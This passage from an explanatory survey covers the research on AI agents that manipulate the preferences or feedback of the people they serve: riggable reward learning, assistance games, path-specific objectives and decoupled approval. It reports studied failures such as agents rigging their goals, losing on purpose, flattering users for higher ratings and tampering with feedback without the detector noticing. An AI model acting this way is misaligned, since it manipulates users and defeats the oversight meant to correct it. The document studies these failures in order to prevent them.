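Alice can argue that she needs the assistant that refuses, just as Ulysses needed a crew that would refuse to untie him. She foresaw that she would ask for fast food and gave her instruction for that occasion, so the assistant learns nothing from her request that she hadn't already taken into account. If assistants always obey the latest request, people lose an option they value, which is using an assistant to keep a resolution.

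The argument is even stronger if the assistant caused the change by soothing Alice's worries to make her easier to please. If her original wishes had determined its score, it would not have gained from doing this.

However, the Sirens affected Ulysses only while he could hear them, and once the ship had passed he was glad that the crew had ignored him. The crew followed the preferences he had both before and after the song. If Alice still wants fast food a year later, she never becomes glad of the refusals. She is then more like Parfit's Russian nobleman, whose wife must hold him to ideals he no longer has.

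The later Alice has to live on the diet, and she may also know something that the earlier Alice didn't. Her doctor may have told her that the original health problem is gone. Or she may be diabetic and need a sugary drink quickly because her blood sugar has dropped, in which case an assistant that refuses all requests for unhealthy food is dangerous.

It seems reasonable for the assistant to enforce a commitment like Alice's when it is short and narrow, and when she is likely to return to her earlier view. The case weakens as the commitment gets longer, because she is more likely to have changed her mind for good reasons. Alice could allow for this when she gives the instruction by setting an end date, exempting medical needs, and telling the assistant to lift the ban only if she repeats her request after two days. A craving would usually pass in that time, while a real change of mind would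 last. But if the assistant had spent months persuading her to stop worrying, that change would last too.

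## Can an agent learn what a person wants without steering the answer?

The agents in the last section knew a person's preferences accurately from the start, but a real assistant starts with a rough guess and has to learn the rest from what the person says and does. If it finished learning before it began to act, a wrong answer would only be a measurement error. But people usually want an assistant to keep learning while it works, so that they can correct it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out that this gives the agent an incentive to influence the person's answers, because its score depends on which goal it ends up with and some goals are easier to satisfy than others.

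Suppose an assistant will plan Alice's meals for a year based on her answer to one question, whether she would rather eat healthily or eat whatever she likes. If the second goal is easier to satisfy, the assistant does best to ask her late in the evening, when she is hungry. It doesn't have to lie, and her answer may be sincere.

### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, and who will ask one parent which to choose and treat the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the outcome scores 10 if the child adopts the banker's reward function, $R_B$, and 1 if the child adopts the doctor's, $R_D$.

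A learning process $\rho$ is a rule that turns a complete history $h$ of actions and observations into probabilities for the candidate reward functions. For example, the history "asked the mother, heard 'banker'" gives $R_B$ a probability of 1. Each candidate here scores a whole history, not a single step. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

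where $\xi$ is the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs at the start about how the world will respond. The agent scores each history by the goal it would have learned in that history. This is much like the final objective, which scored everything by the preferences Bob ended up with.

Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

| What the child believes beforehand | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Learning process |
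|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Even chance of each | Even chance of each | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say either | Even chance of each | Even chance of each | Uninfluenceable |

In the first case the child isn't learning anything. Choosing which parent to ask is choosing the career.

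A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot expect to move its goal in any particular direction. To state this exactly, let $e_\rho(h)$ be the average of the candidate reward functions after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point $h_m$ that the history might have reached, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. In the first row of the table it is $R_B$ if the child plans to ask the mother and $R_D$ if the child plans to ask the father, so the process is riggable. In the other two rows it is $\tfrac12(R_B+R_D)$ either way. Ordinary evidence has this property too. If you expected the bathroom scales to show more than your present estimate of your weight, you would already have raised the estimate.

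A process is *uninfluenceable* if some fact about the world fixes the reward function and the agent's observations are only evidence about that fact. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The third row passes this test. The child is either in a world where both parents would say "banker" or in one where both would say "doctor", and asking either parent reveals which.

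The second row fails because of the world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. A child who asks the mother hears "banker" and becomes certain of $R_B$. This world is still possible given that answer, so $R_B$ must be the right goal in it. A child who asks the father hears "doctor" and becomes certain of $R_D$, so by the same reasoning $R_D$ must be the right goal there too. No rule can make both goals certain in the same world, and the child's career there depends on which parent the child asks.

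### Losing at chess on purpose

This can be harmful even though the child cannot tell in advance which parent will give the easier answer. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can flip a switch that swaps the two goals without changing which side it will play.

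The process is unriggable because the agent is equally likely to want white or black to win whether or not it flips the switch. But if it flips the switch, it will always want its opponent to win. Suppose it wins half its games when it tries and can always lose on purpose. Leaving the switch alone is then worth ½, and flipping it is worth 1. The agent therefore flips the switch and loses on purpose, which is the opposite of what its designers wanted. Unriggability prevents the agent from changing how likely each goal is, but the agent can still influence which goal it has in which circumstances.

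Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If we describe the possible worlds in enough detail, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, so the same policies are optimal under both. For the second row of the table, the counterpart uses $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ if both parents would say banker, $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ if both would say doctor, and $\tfrac12(R_B+R_D)$ if they would disagree. A child who has heard "banker" from the mother doesn't know whether the father agrees, so the expected reward function is the average of the two remaining cases, which is exactly $R_B$.

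This theorem does not guarantee that the agent will have a good goal. An uninfluenceable goal depends only on facts that the agent cannot change, but those may be the wrong facts to base a goal on. For example, the chess process is unriggable, so it also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, and an agent with that counterpart would still flip the switch and lose.

### Worse by every candidate goal

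A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse whichever goal turns out to be right. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function, the child still asks her, because it will then be judged by the banker's reward function and score $10-1=9$, whereas asking the father would mean being judged by the doctor's and scoring only 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 by the banker's and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's.

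Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if all its possible outcomes score lower, on every candidate reward function, than all the possible outcomes of some other policy. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never does this, but that any riggable process can be made to produce such a sacrifice by relabelling, which means keeping the way the agent learns and changing only which reward functions it learns about. So if a riggable agent behaves well, its designer was lucky in the particular reward functions it had to choose between.

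They also trained agents on the career problem by Q-learning, in a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent treats the careers as equally likely until it asks a parent, then adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. The other agent's goal is the career the mother would name if the agent went straight to her, whether or not it does. The scores below treat the mother's answer as correct.

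| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent | Agent that uses what the mother would say |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
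| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four turns asking a question whose answer it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only once it hears the answer. In the second row, it again knows the answer but avoids asking, because asking would leave it with a goal worth less than 1. While its goal is formally undecided, the money counts for half of 10, so the agent scores 4.9 by its own measure.

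The third row depends on treating the mother as the authority. If either parent's answer were good enough, the standard agent would be right to ask the nearer one. The first two rows don't depend on this in the same way, because the detour in the first is wasteful whichever career is the right one, and both parents give the same answer in the second.

### Assistance games

An agent can avoid rigging if it treats the person's preferences as a hidden fact and the person's behaviour as evidence about them. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The best-known version is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a fixed reward function that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined it formally in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The game starts with a randomly drawn world state and preference parameter θ, and at each step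 both players act and receive the reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$.

The human and the robot share the reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one example, a human can make two items of stationery, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot initially assigns equal probability to every value of $\theta$.

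Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that watched this and assumed the human was acting as if alone would infer only that θ is above ½. It would guess 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that the human has almost no preference between them and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore loses 0.04 on their own work but gains 3.2 from the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from their natural behaviour when they know a machine is learning from it.

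The robot cannot rig θ, because θ was drawn at random before the robot acted. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those in the last section, a direct learner's only reason to influence the user's answers is to make them more informative. One of those conditions, that the user's answers are private to the agent, is again at best roughly true of people.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes the assumption that θ never changes. It lets θ differ in each round, and both players receive the reward for that round's θ. This handles preferences that drift. But if the assistant could affect the next round's θ, adding up the rewards across rounds would give the real-time objective, which favoured converting Bob.

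### What the agent has to assume about people

Direct learning works only as well as the agent's model of how preferences produce behaviour. Jessica Taylor gave an example in a discussion of Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). An agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a man likes heroin, making it worth 5 to him, and a 60% chance that he dislikes it, making it worth −5. It assumes that he will report his taste correctly 80% of the time whether or not he has had the drug. Giving him heroin has an expected value of $0.4\times5-0.6\times5=-1$, and his answer would be equally informative either way, so the agent doesn't give him the drug.

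The assumption is false, since a man who has had heroin may ask for more regardless of what he thought of it before. But the agent doesn't foresee this, so it doesn't plan to exploit it. The danger arises if somebody else gives him heroin and he asks for more. The agent then raises its estimate of the probability that he likes it from 40% to 73%, values another dose at about 2.3, and supplies one.

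Armstrong worried about a different mistake, in which the agent correctly predicts that the man will ask for more heroin once he has had some, but models people as perfectly rational. It would then infer that he has a conditional preference for heroin after someone has forced it on him, since that fits both his earlier refusal and his later requests. If satisfying that preference scores well, the agent has a reason to force heroin on him. Under its model, doing so wouldn't change his preferences, because he had this conditional preference all along.

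Paul Christiano replied that the problem disappears in any natural model, where a person's values are fixed before the agent's first action and influence what the person says. That does seem to follow from such a model. Armstrong answered that he had not seen a decent model of this kind, and Christiano agreed that specifying how observations relate to preferences is very hard.

More data may not help, because nobody ever observes θ. The agent cannot check its model of the person against θ, so the designer has to supply the model. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing someone's behaviour cannot settle their preferences if we don't know how rational they are. For example, a person who likes apples and a person who buys them only out of habit will make the same purchases.

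### What the person would have said

The second construction doesn't require a theory of how rational people are. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody sealed in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence what that function is. If we tell it instead to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a third instruction, to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if we had never turned the agent on. The agent can still forge a message, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the person would otherwise have written.

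To apply this generally, the designer picks a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ that is unlikely to influence the person much. In each possible environment, the agent's goal is the one it would have learned by following that policy:

$$P(R\mid\eta,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_{\text{safe}},\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The grid agent that used the mother's answer was an example, and its safe policy was to walk straight to the mother.

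If the safe policy is to do nothing, a recommender serves the preferences Bob would have had without it, so it gains nothing by converting him. The method also improves on freezing Alice's first answer, because it can account for changes the assistant didn't cause. If her doctor tells her that her health problem is gone, and would have told her without the assistant, the assistant takes the news into account. If the assistant itself soothed away her worries, it disregards that change. Choosing the safe policy means choosing a baseline, which the next section discusses.

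The agent still has to predict what the person would have said. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this from experience if the same process produces people's answers in the real world and the imagined one. The agent can check its predictions directly only by following the safe policy for a while and hearing the person's answers.

Neither construction removes the assistant's incentive, described in the last section, to frighten Alice away from fast food, because what she eats still affects its score.

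### Interrogation, and corrections that don't count

Agents of both kinds keep a reason to seek information. Usually we want that, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. Suppose an assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to want salads or fast food, and she rates a meal at 10 if it is what she wants and 0 if it isn't. Guessing earns an average of 5 points a meal and knowing earns 10, so over a year of three meals a day, the answer is worth 5,475 points. If Alice refused to say and the assistant had no gentler way to find out, it would gain from interrogating her even if she rated the interrogation at −5,000.

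People also have less room to change their minds about the process. A direct learner ignores a correction if the correction is uninformative according to its model. This is useful when the correction is mistaken, but dangerous when the model is wrong. An agent that serves the counterfactual Alice ignores any correction she wouldn't have made without the agent's influence. If its encouragement gets her to try cooking and she loves it, the agent disregards her enthusiasm because she wouldn't have tried cooking otherwise.

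Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent can affect the modifications. To prevent this, the designer has to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no specification of human values will stay adequate once it stops responding to the people it governs, partly because AI systems change what words like "consent" mean. On this view, an uninfluenceable process would lock in a specification that will become inadequate.

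Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent is naive about its own learning process, as their earlier agent was about its reward function, so it has no reason to protect that process. People regain the power to amend the agent, because if the learning goes wrong they can replace the process with one that simply uses the reward function they have provided.

### If asking creates the preference

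All of this assumes that the person already has a preference to learn. *Constructive Alignment* draws on decades of psychology to argue that people often build a preference while answering, so asking is itself an intervention. In a well-known case, more people choose a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, especially if they had no firm view beforehand. If the interaction produces the preference, θ didn't exist when the game began and the robot has nothing to infer.

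In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI-written replies and picked the better one. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant praised the accuracy of a reply they had just rejected, even though it contained obvious errors.

This shows that people's judgements about unfamiliar text are weakly held, which is a problem for training models on them. The participants may still have had a preference to begin with, since some of their justifications fitted the reply they had originally chosen, even though they hadn't noticed the swap. Wu also cites earlier experiments on people's own moral and political attitudes, in which participants noticed more of the swaps, between a third and a half. But in one of these studies, the reversals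 people missed later shifted how they intended to vote, so even on these subjects the procedure can change what it measures.

A person's answer can also change while their preference stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game and had them compare pairs of routes. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording shifted answers slightly towards the route that earned more points immediately. Both groups had the same scoring rules, so the wording had changed how people turned points into answers. The effect is uncertain because each group had only nine people, and in a later version of the game, a question designed to shift answers one way significantly shifted them towards a pattern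 the researchers hadn't intended. Participants also had a definite goal only because the researchers gave them one.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) offers better evidence that people already have preferences before they are asked. In the study, as few as two of a person's choices predicted their preferences as well as a written description did. If people made up their preferences each time, two choices would predict very little.

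Even so, people often can't answer until someone teaches them something. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Saracay and colleagues describe this as constructing preferences, but their formal model gives each shopper a target item from the start, and the conversation only uncovers which of its features the shopper cares about. The 85% rate would be the same whether the examples revealed a preference or created it.

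The best reply to the objection is that the agent can learn a fact about what the person would say if asked in a particular way, with particular information. That fact exists before the agent does anything, even if the person has no answer in mind yet. The mother in the grid may never have thought about careers, but the agent needs to learn only what she would say if it walked straight over and asked her. Learning can therefore be uninfluenceable even if asking creates the preference, as long as someone other than the agent decides how to ask.

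A customer buying hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. The agent's designer could write one explanation for all customers and define each customer's goal as what they would choose after reading it. The explanation may well create the preference, but the agent gains nothing by steering that preference towards the boots that are easiest to find. If the agent shows the customer this text before doing anything else, it doesn't have to predict what they would choose.

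The drawback is that the designer's choice of text partly determines what the customer wants. If two equally fair explanations would lead the same customer to opposite choices, no further fact about the customer determines which one the designer should use. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a designer could likewise average over contexts. But someone has to list and weight the contexts before the agent starts, because an agent that could affect the weights could manipulate the result.

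Some preferences also take longer to form than any script allows. Alice might come to love cooking only after months of encouragement, and she couldn't learn that from reading a page about it. An agent could find out by following a safe policy that encouraged her for months, but that policy would also change her.

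## Can an agent be made to ignore what it gains by changing preferences?

Even an assistant that scores everything by Alice's original wish to eat well has a reason to hide an article that would calm her worries about her health, because reading it could lead her to eat less well, which would lower the assistant's score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes this reason by having the agent score every action as if Alice's preferences would develop the same way whatever it did.

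"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example, because there may be no ethical ranking of them, or nobody we would trust to write one down. A market price can be delicate for a legal reason, since rewarding a trading program for moving the price may amount to market manipulation. Everything else is *robust* state, which the agent may try to control. The designer has to decide which parts of the world are delicate.

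### Leaving one effect out of the score

To score an action $a$, the designer chooses a default action $\bar a$ and asks how the delicate variables $Z$ would develop after it. The path-specific objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}\right]$$

where $U$ is total reward, $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow later, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate variables would take after the default action. The agent counts all the other results of $a$ as usual.

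In the earlier example, hiding the article raises the day's total from 10 to 30, because Alice keeps choosing healthy food for the two meals that the assistant doesn't order. The default here is to leave the article alone, which would lead Alice to read it and lose her taste for salads. The path-specific score is calculated with this loss for every action, so hiding the article scores 10, the same as leaving it alone. In the causal diagram, no path now leads from the assistant's action through Alice's preferences to the score, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on her preferences.

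Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person standing beside a river blocks the short route, and the agent can shove them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Scores 1 and ends | Scores 1 and ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Scores 10 and ends |
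| Barge | Person falls in, scores 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, then takes the short way and scores 10. If the person's position is marked as delicate, a path-specific agent plans as if that position will stay the same. Under that assumption, barging would leave the short way blocked, so the agent takes the long way and scores 1.

A penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked here, because it would have made the ordinary agent's plan worth −1. The path-specific agent behaves well without needing a penalty, which matters more when the delicate thing is a person's outlook and nobody knows what the penalty should be.

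The agent doesn't try to keep the person on the path either. If they fall in for some other reason, it takes the short way and collects its 10, because it gets no reward for helping them out. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, argue that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is often better than having one to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

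### Choosing what would have happened anyway

The objective depends on what the designer assumes about the course of the person's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three baselines.

| Baseline | How preferences are assumed to develop | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | As they would if a chosen policy were acting | A simulator good enough to run that policy |
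| Natural drift | By a rule written in advance | Knowledge of how such preferences usually change |
| Fixed state | They stay as they are now | A reading of them, and little change to come |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and the other two rougher substitutes. With a trusted policy of leaving articles alone, Alice's assistant correctly expects her to choose fast food. With a fixed state, it expects her to keep choosing salads, so it might fill her fridge with food she won't eat. In either case, it gains nothing by hiding the article. The frozen preference model uses a fixed state, and the counterfactual reward functions in the last section use a trusted policy.

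Any baseline must be independent of the action the agent is considering. If a designer set it to the preference changes the agent actually causes, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning. A company could make this mistake without noticing if it estimated "natural" drift from the records of people who had been using its recommender all along.

### Why a trial cannot measure the score

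The designer generally can't learn an action's path-specific score, even from a large randomised trial. Suppose a feed can show political or apolitical posts. Each kind keeps half of users online for a long session, and long sessions leave people agitated. A user clicks 4 times in a short session, 8 times in a long session if calm, and 10 times in a long session if agitated.

The path-specific score for political posts combines the session length each user would have with political posts and the mood that user would have with apolitical ones. If the same users have long sessions with either kind of post, half of users click 10 times and half click 4 times, for an average of 7. But political posts may instead lead to long sessions for exactly the users who would have short ones with apolitical posts. Then half of users have a long session in a calm mood and click 8 times, while the rest have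 a short session and click 4 times, for an average of 6.

A trial would produce the same data in both cases, because each user sees only one of the two feeds that evening. Session length causes the problem because it affects clicks both directly, which the score should include, and through mood, which the score should leave out. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that variables of this kind make a path-specific effect impossible to identify from experiments. This problem doesn't arise for effects within a single step.

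A designer can get an answer by adding an assumption. For instance, assuming that each user's two possible sessions are statistically independent gives a score of 6.5. A designer can also run the same simulated user through both feeds, though the answer is then only as accurate as the simulation. An error in either method may lead the agent to choose a worse action, but it doesn't restore the incentive to change preferences, because the assumed preferences still don't depend on what the agent does.

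### A recommender that changes its own audience

Krueger and colleagues studied systems that improve their results by changing their own inputs. A program that predicts clicks, for example, can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. They suspected that some training methods would teach a learner to change its users even when it was supposed to ignore the future.

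Krueger and colleagues first tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step, so a learner that counts only the present reward should never cooperate. Ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did, but they often cooperated under population-based training, which trains a group of learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the selection favoured those benefiting from earlier cooperation. One-step Q-learning also kept cooperating in three runs out of five, without this selection. Setting the horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent.

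In the recommender simulation, users grow more interested in any topic they are shown, and they come back more often if they liked it. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, and it also made users' interests change faster and further. The training increased these changes only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the chance to gain by changing users' interests.

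Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, in which the designer runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, so that the users a learner has just changed go to another learner. This nearly eliminated the unwanted cooperation in most versions of the small tests but did not work well in the recommender simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that each learner eventually returns to users it has changed before, so swapping only weakens the incentive. When they reran the simulation, swapping at first slowed learning and users' interests drifted less, but later it made the recommenders more accurate and interests drifted more.

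They also tried path-specific scoring in the same simulation. They marked interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. The score that decided which recommenders to copy was then calculated as if users' interests had followed a baseline. They used random recommendations for the trusted policy, and assumed for natural drift that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at each step.

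Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed but did not stop the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy. The trusted policy did slightly better than the others. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which in this simulation makes them like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

### When nobody is aiming at the harm

Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a delicate state *stable* if unintended influence mostly doesn't harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

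People's political views may be fairly stable, since most people hear arguments from many sides and can think for themselves. But a recommender may radicalise someone as a side effect, if the posts that most interest them are also the ones that would radicalise them. Harmless cases can't prove that a state is stable, because a single case like this is enough to show that it isn't. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues is not encouraging, because the feed shifted people's opinions and may have gained nothing by doing so.

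Chatbots may have similar side effects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Such an answer might settle a question of values for a user instead of encouraging them to consult their own values. The preference model sometimes scored these answers above the available alternatives, though it did not strongly favor them. If the score reflects only how satisfied the user is at that moment, the chatbot isn't rewarded for any dependence that develops later, but the dependence can still develop.

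### Scoring by the preferences the person would have had

The *natural-shifts* objective, one of those that Carroll and colleagues compare, applies a similar idea to the scoring of each step. It uses the preferences the person would have had at that step under the inaction policy:

$$U_{\text{NS}}(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}\mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

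The natural-shifts objective avoids some of the lock-in that the initial-reward objective causes. Suppose Bob believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts, and three steps remain. If the system did nothing, he would return to his ordinary self after one step. The natural-shifts system therefore shows him one video, for a reward of 100, and then does nothing for two steps, for a reward of 10 each.

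A path-specific system would keep showing Bob videos, as the naive agent did. It restarts its baseline from his actual preferences at every decision, which also let the barging agent respond when the person fell in. Once influenced, Bob prefers a video to inaction, and the baseline gives all later steps the same value whichever the system chooses, so the system chooses the video.

The natural-shifts objective also has failures. Without the assistant's influence, Derek would keep longing to be a poet, so the assistant still pushes him into a life he will hate. The agent may also gain by changing a person's real preferences if these affect what the person does, as with the initial-reward objective.

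A less obvious problem is that an agent that ignores what it gains by changing people also ignores what it loses. In the earlier clickbait example, an ordinary user's engagement was 15 for clickbait and 10 for news, but clickbait left the user disillusioned. If serving news counts as inaction, the user never loses trust in the natural course. The natural-shifts recommender therefore scores clickbait at 15 at every step and serves nothing else, while the real user stops engaging with it. A far-sighted ordinary recommender would have served news.

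A designer could avoid this by marking trust as robust, as the recommender simulation did with loyalty. The agent would then have an incentive to win people's trust, whether or not it deserved that trust.

### Putting a price on influence

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, keep users' current preferences in the objective but add a penalty for shifting them. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers users' preferences from these choices and predicts how a new recommender would change them, so a company can examine the likely shifts before releasing the recommender.

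They then define some "safe shifts", which are courses of preference change they expect to be unproblematic. One is no change at all. The other is the change a random recommender would produce, which stands in for life without a recommender. Ideally, they would use the preferences someone would develop with access to all content and full control over how their tastes changed, but nobody has data on such a person. The recommender maximises a weighted sum

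$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the value of the item the user picks, judged by their current preferences $u_t$, their initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ they would have had with random recommendations.

They tested this on simulated users who choose their own preferences partly for convenience, as in the theory of Bernheim and colleagues. The simulation also made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave the recommender a reason to shift users towards those tastes. The results below are for recommenders trained over a long horizon, with equal weights in the penalised version.

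| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Ordinary | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender led users to enjoy things that had slightly negative value overall by their original preferences. The penalised one scored about 30% lower on current enjoyment but much better on the other two standards. The result was nearly as good when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, which is all a real company would have. The model's estimate of the ordinary recommender's total was too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but its estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

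A penalty doesn't remove the incentive, because the first term still rewards changing people. With equal weights, and inaction as Bob's natural course, converting him never scores more than inaction at his usual ratings. But if the videos led him to rate each later one at 300, showing him videos throughout would score more than inaction over six or more steps. A more persuasive system needs a larger penalty, and the designer has to set the weights before knowing how persuasive the system will be.

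The users were simulated, and the method relies on an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences. The random recommender is also a doubtful standard of what is natural, because random recommendations caused drift in Krueger and colleagues' simulation.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

An agent may also change the person while collecting feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to make them more inclined to give high ratings. The paper's remedy is to draw two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, and training uses only that feedback.

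Suppose the user's honest approval is 5 for useful help and 2 for flattery, and flattery puts them in such a good mood that they add 10 to any rating they give next. An agent that asks about what it has just done gets 5 for help and 12 for flattery, so it learns to flatter. With decoupled approval, the good mood is equally likely to coincide with a question about help or about flattery. If the agent flatters with probability $p$, the average ratings are

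$$5+10p \ \text{ for help} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2+10p\ \text{ for flattery}$$

Help is ahead by 3 whatever $p$ is, so the agent learns to help.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the agent's feedback, so an agent could corrupt it by pushing a block. The agents below learned by policy gradients, except the standard one, which used a form of Q-learning.

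| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent whose feedback was beyond its reach moved the blocks enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent did no worse. Most of the improvement came from short-sighted training on approval, which both approval agents had. The approval agent without decoupling never went looking for the blocks, but it tampered when it came across them on its way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues also added a penalty from a tampering detector to standard training. This agent eventually learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

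The guarantee assumes that an action shifts the feedback on every possible question by the same amount. A cheerful mood might do that, but a change of preferences usually doesn't. A conspiracy video raises Bob's rating of such videos from −100 to 100 and lowers his rating of inaction from 10 to −100. If the system shows him a video with probability $p$ and then asks about an independently drawn action, his average ratings are $-100+200p$ for videos and $10-110p$ for inaction. Videos get the higher average rating when $p$ is above about 0.35. Decoupled approval therefore protects Bob if the system starts with $p$ below this threshold, but trains it to show him only videos if it starts above. This is still somewhat better than asking him about the action the system has just taken, which favours videos from any starting point.

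### Related tests on language models

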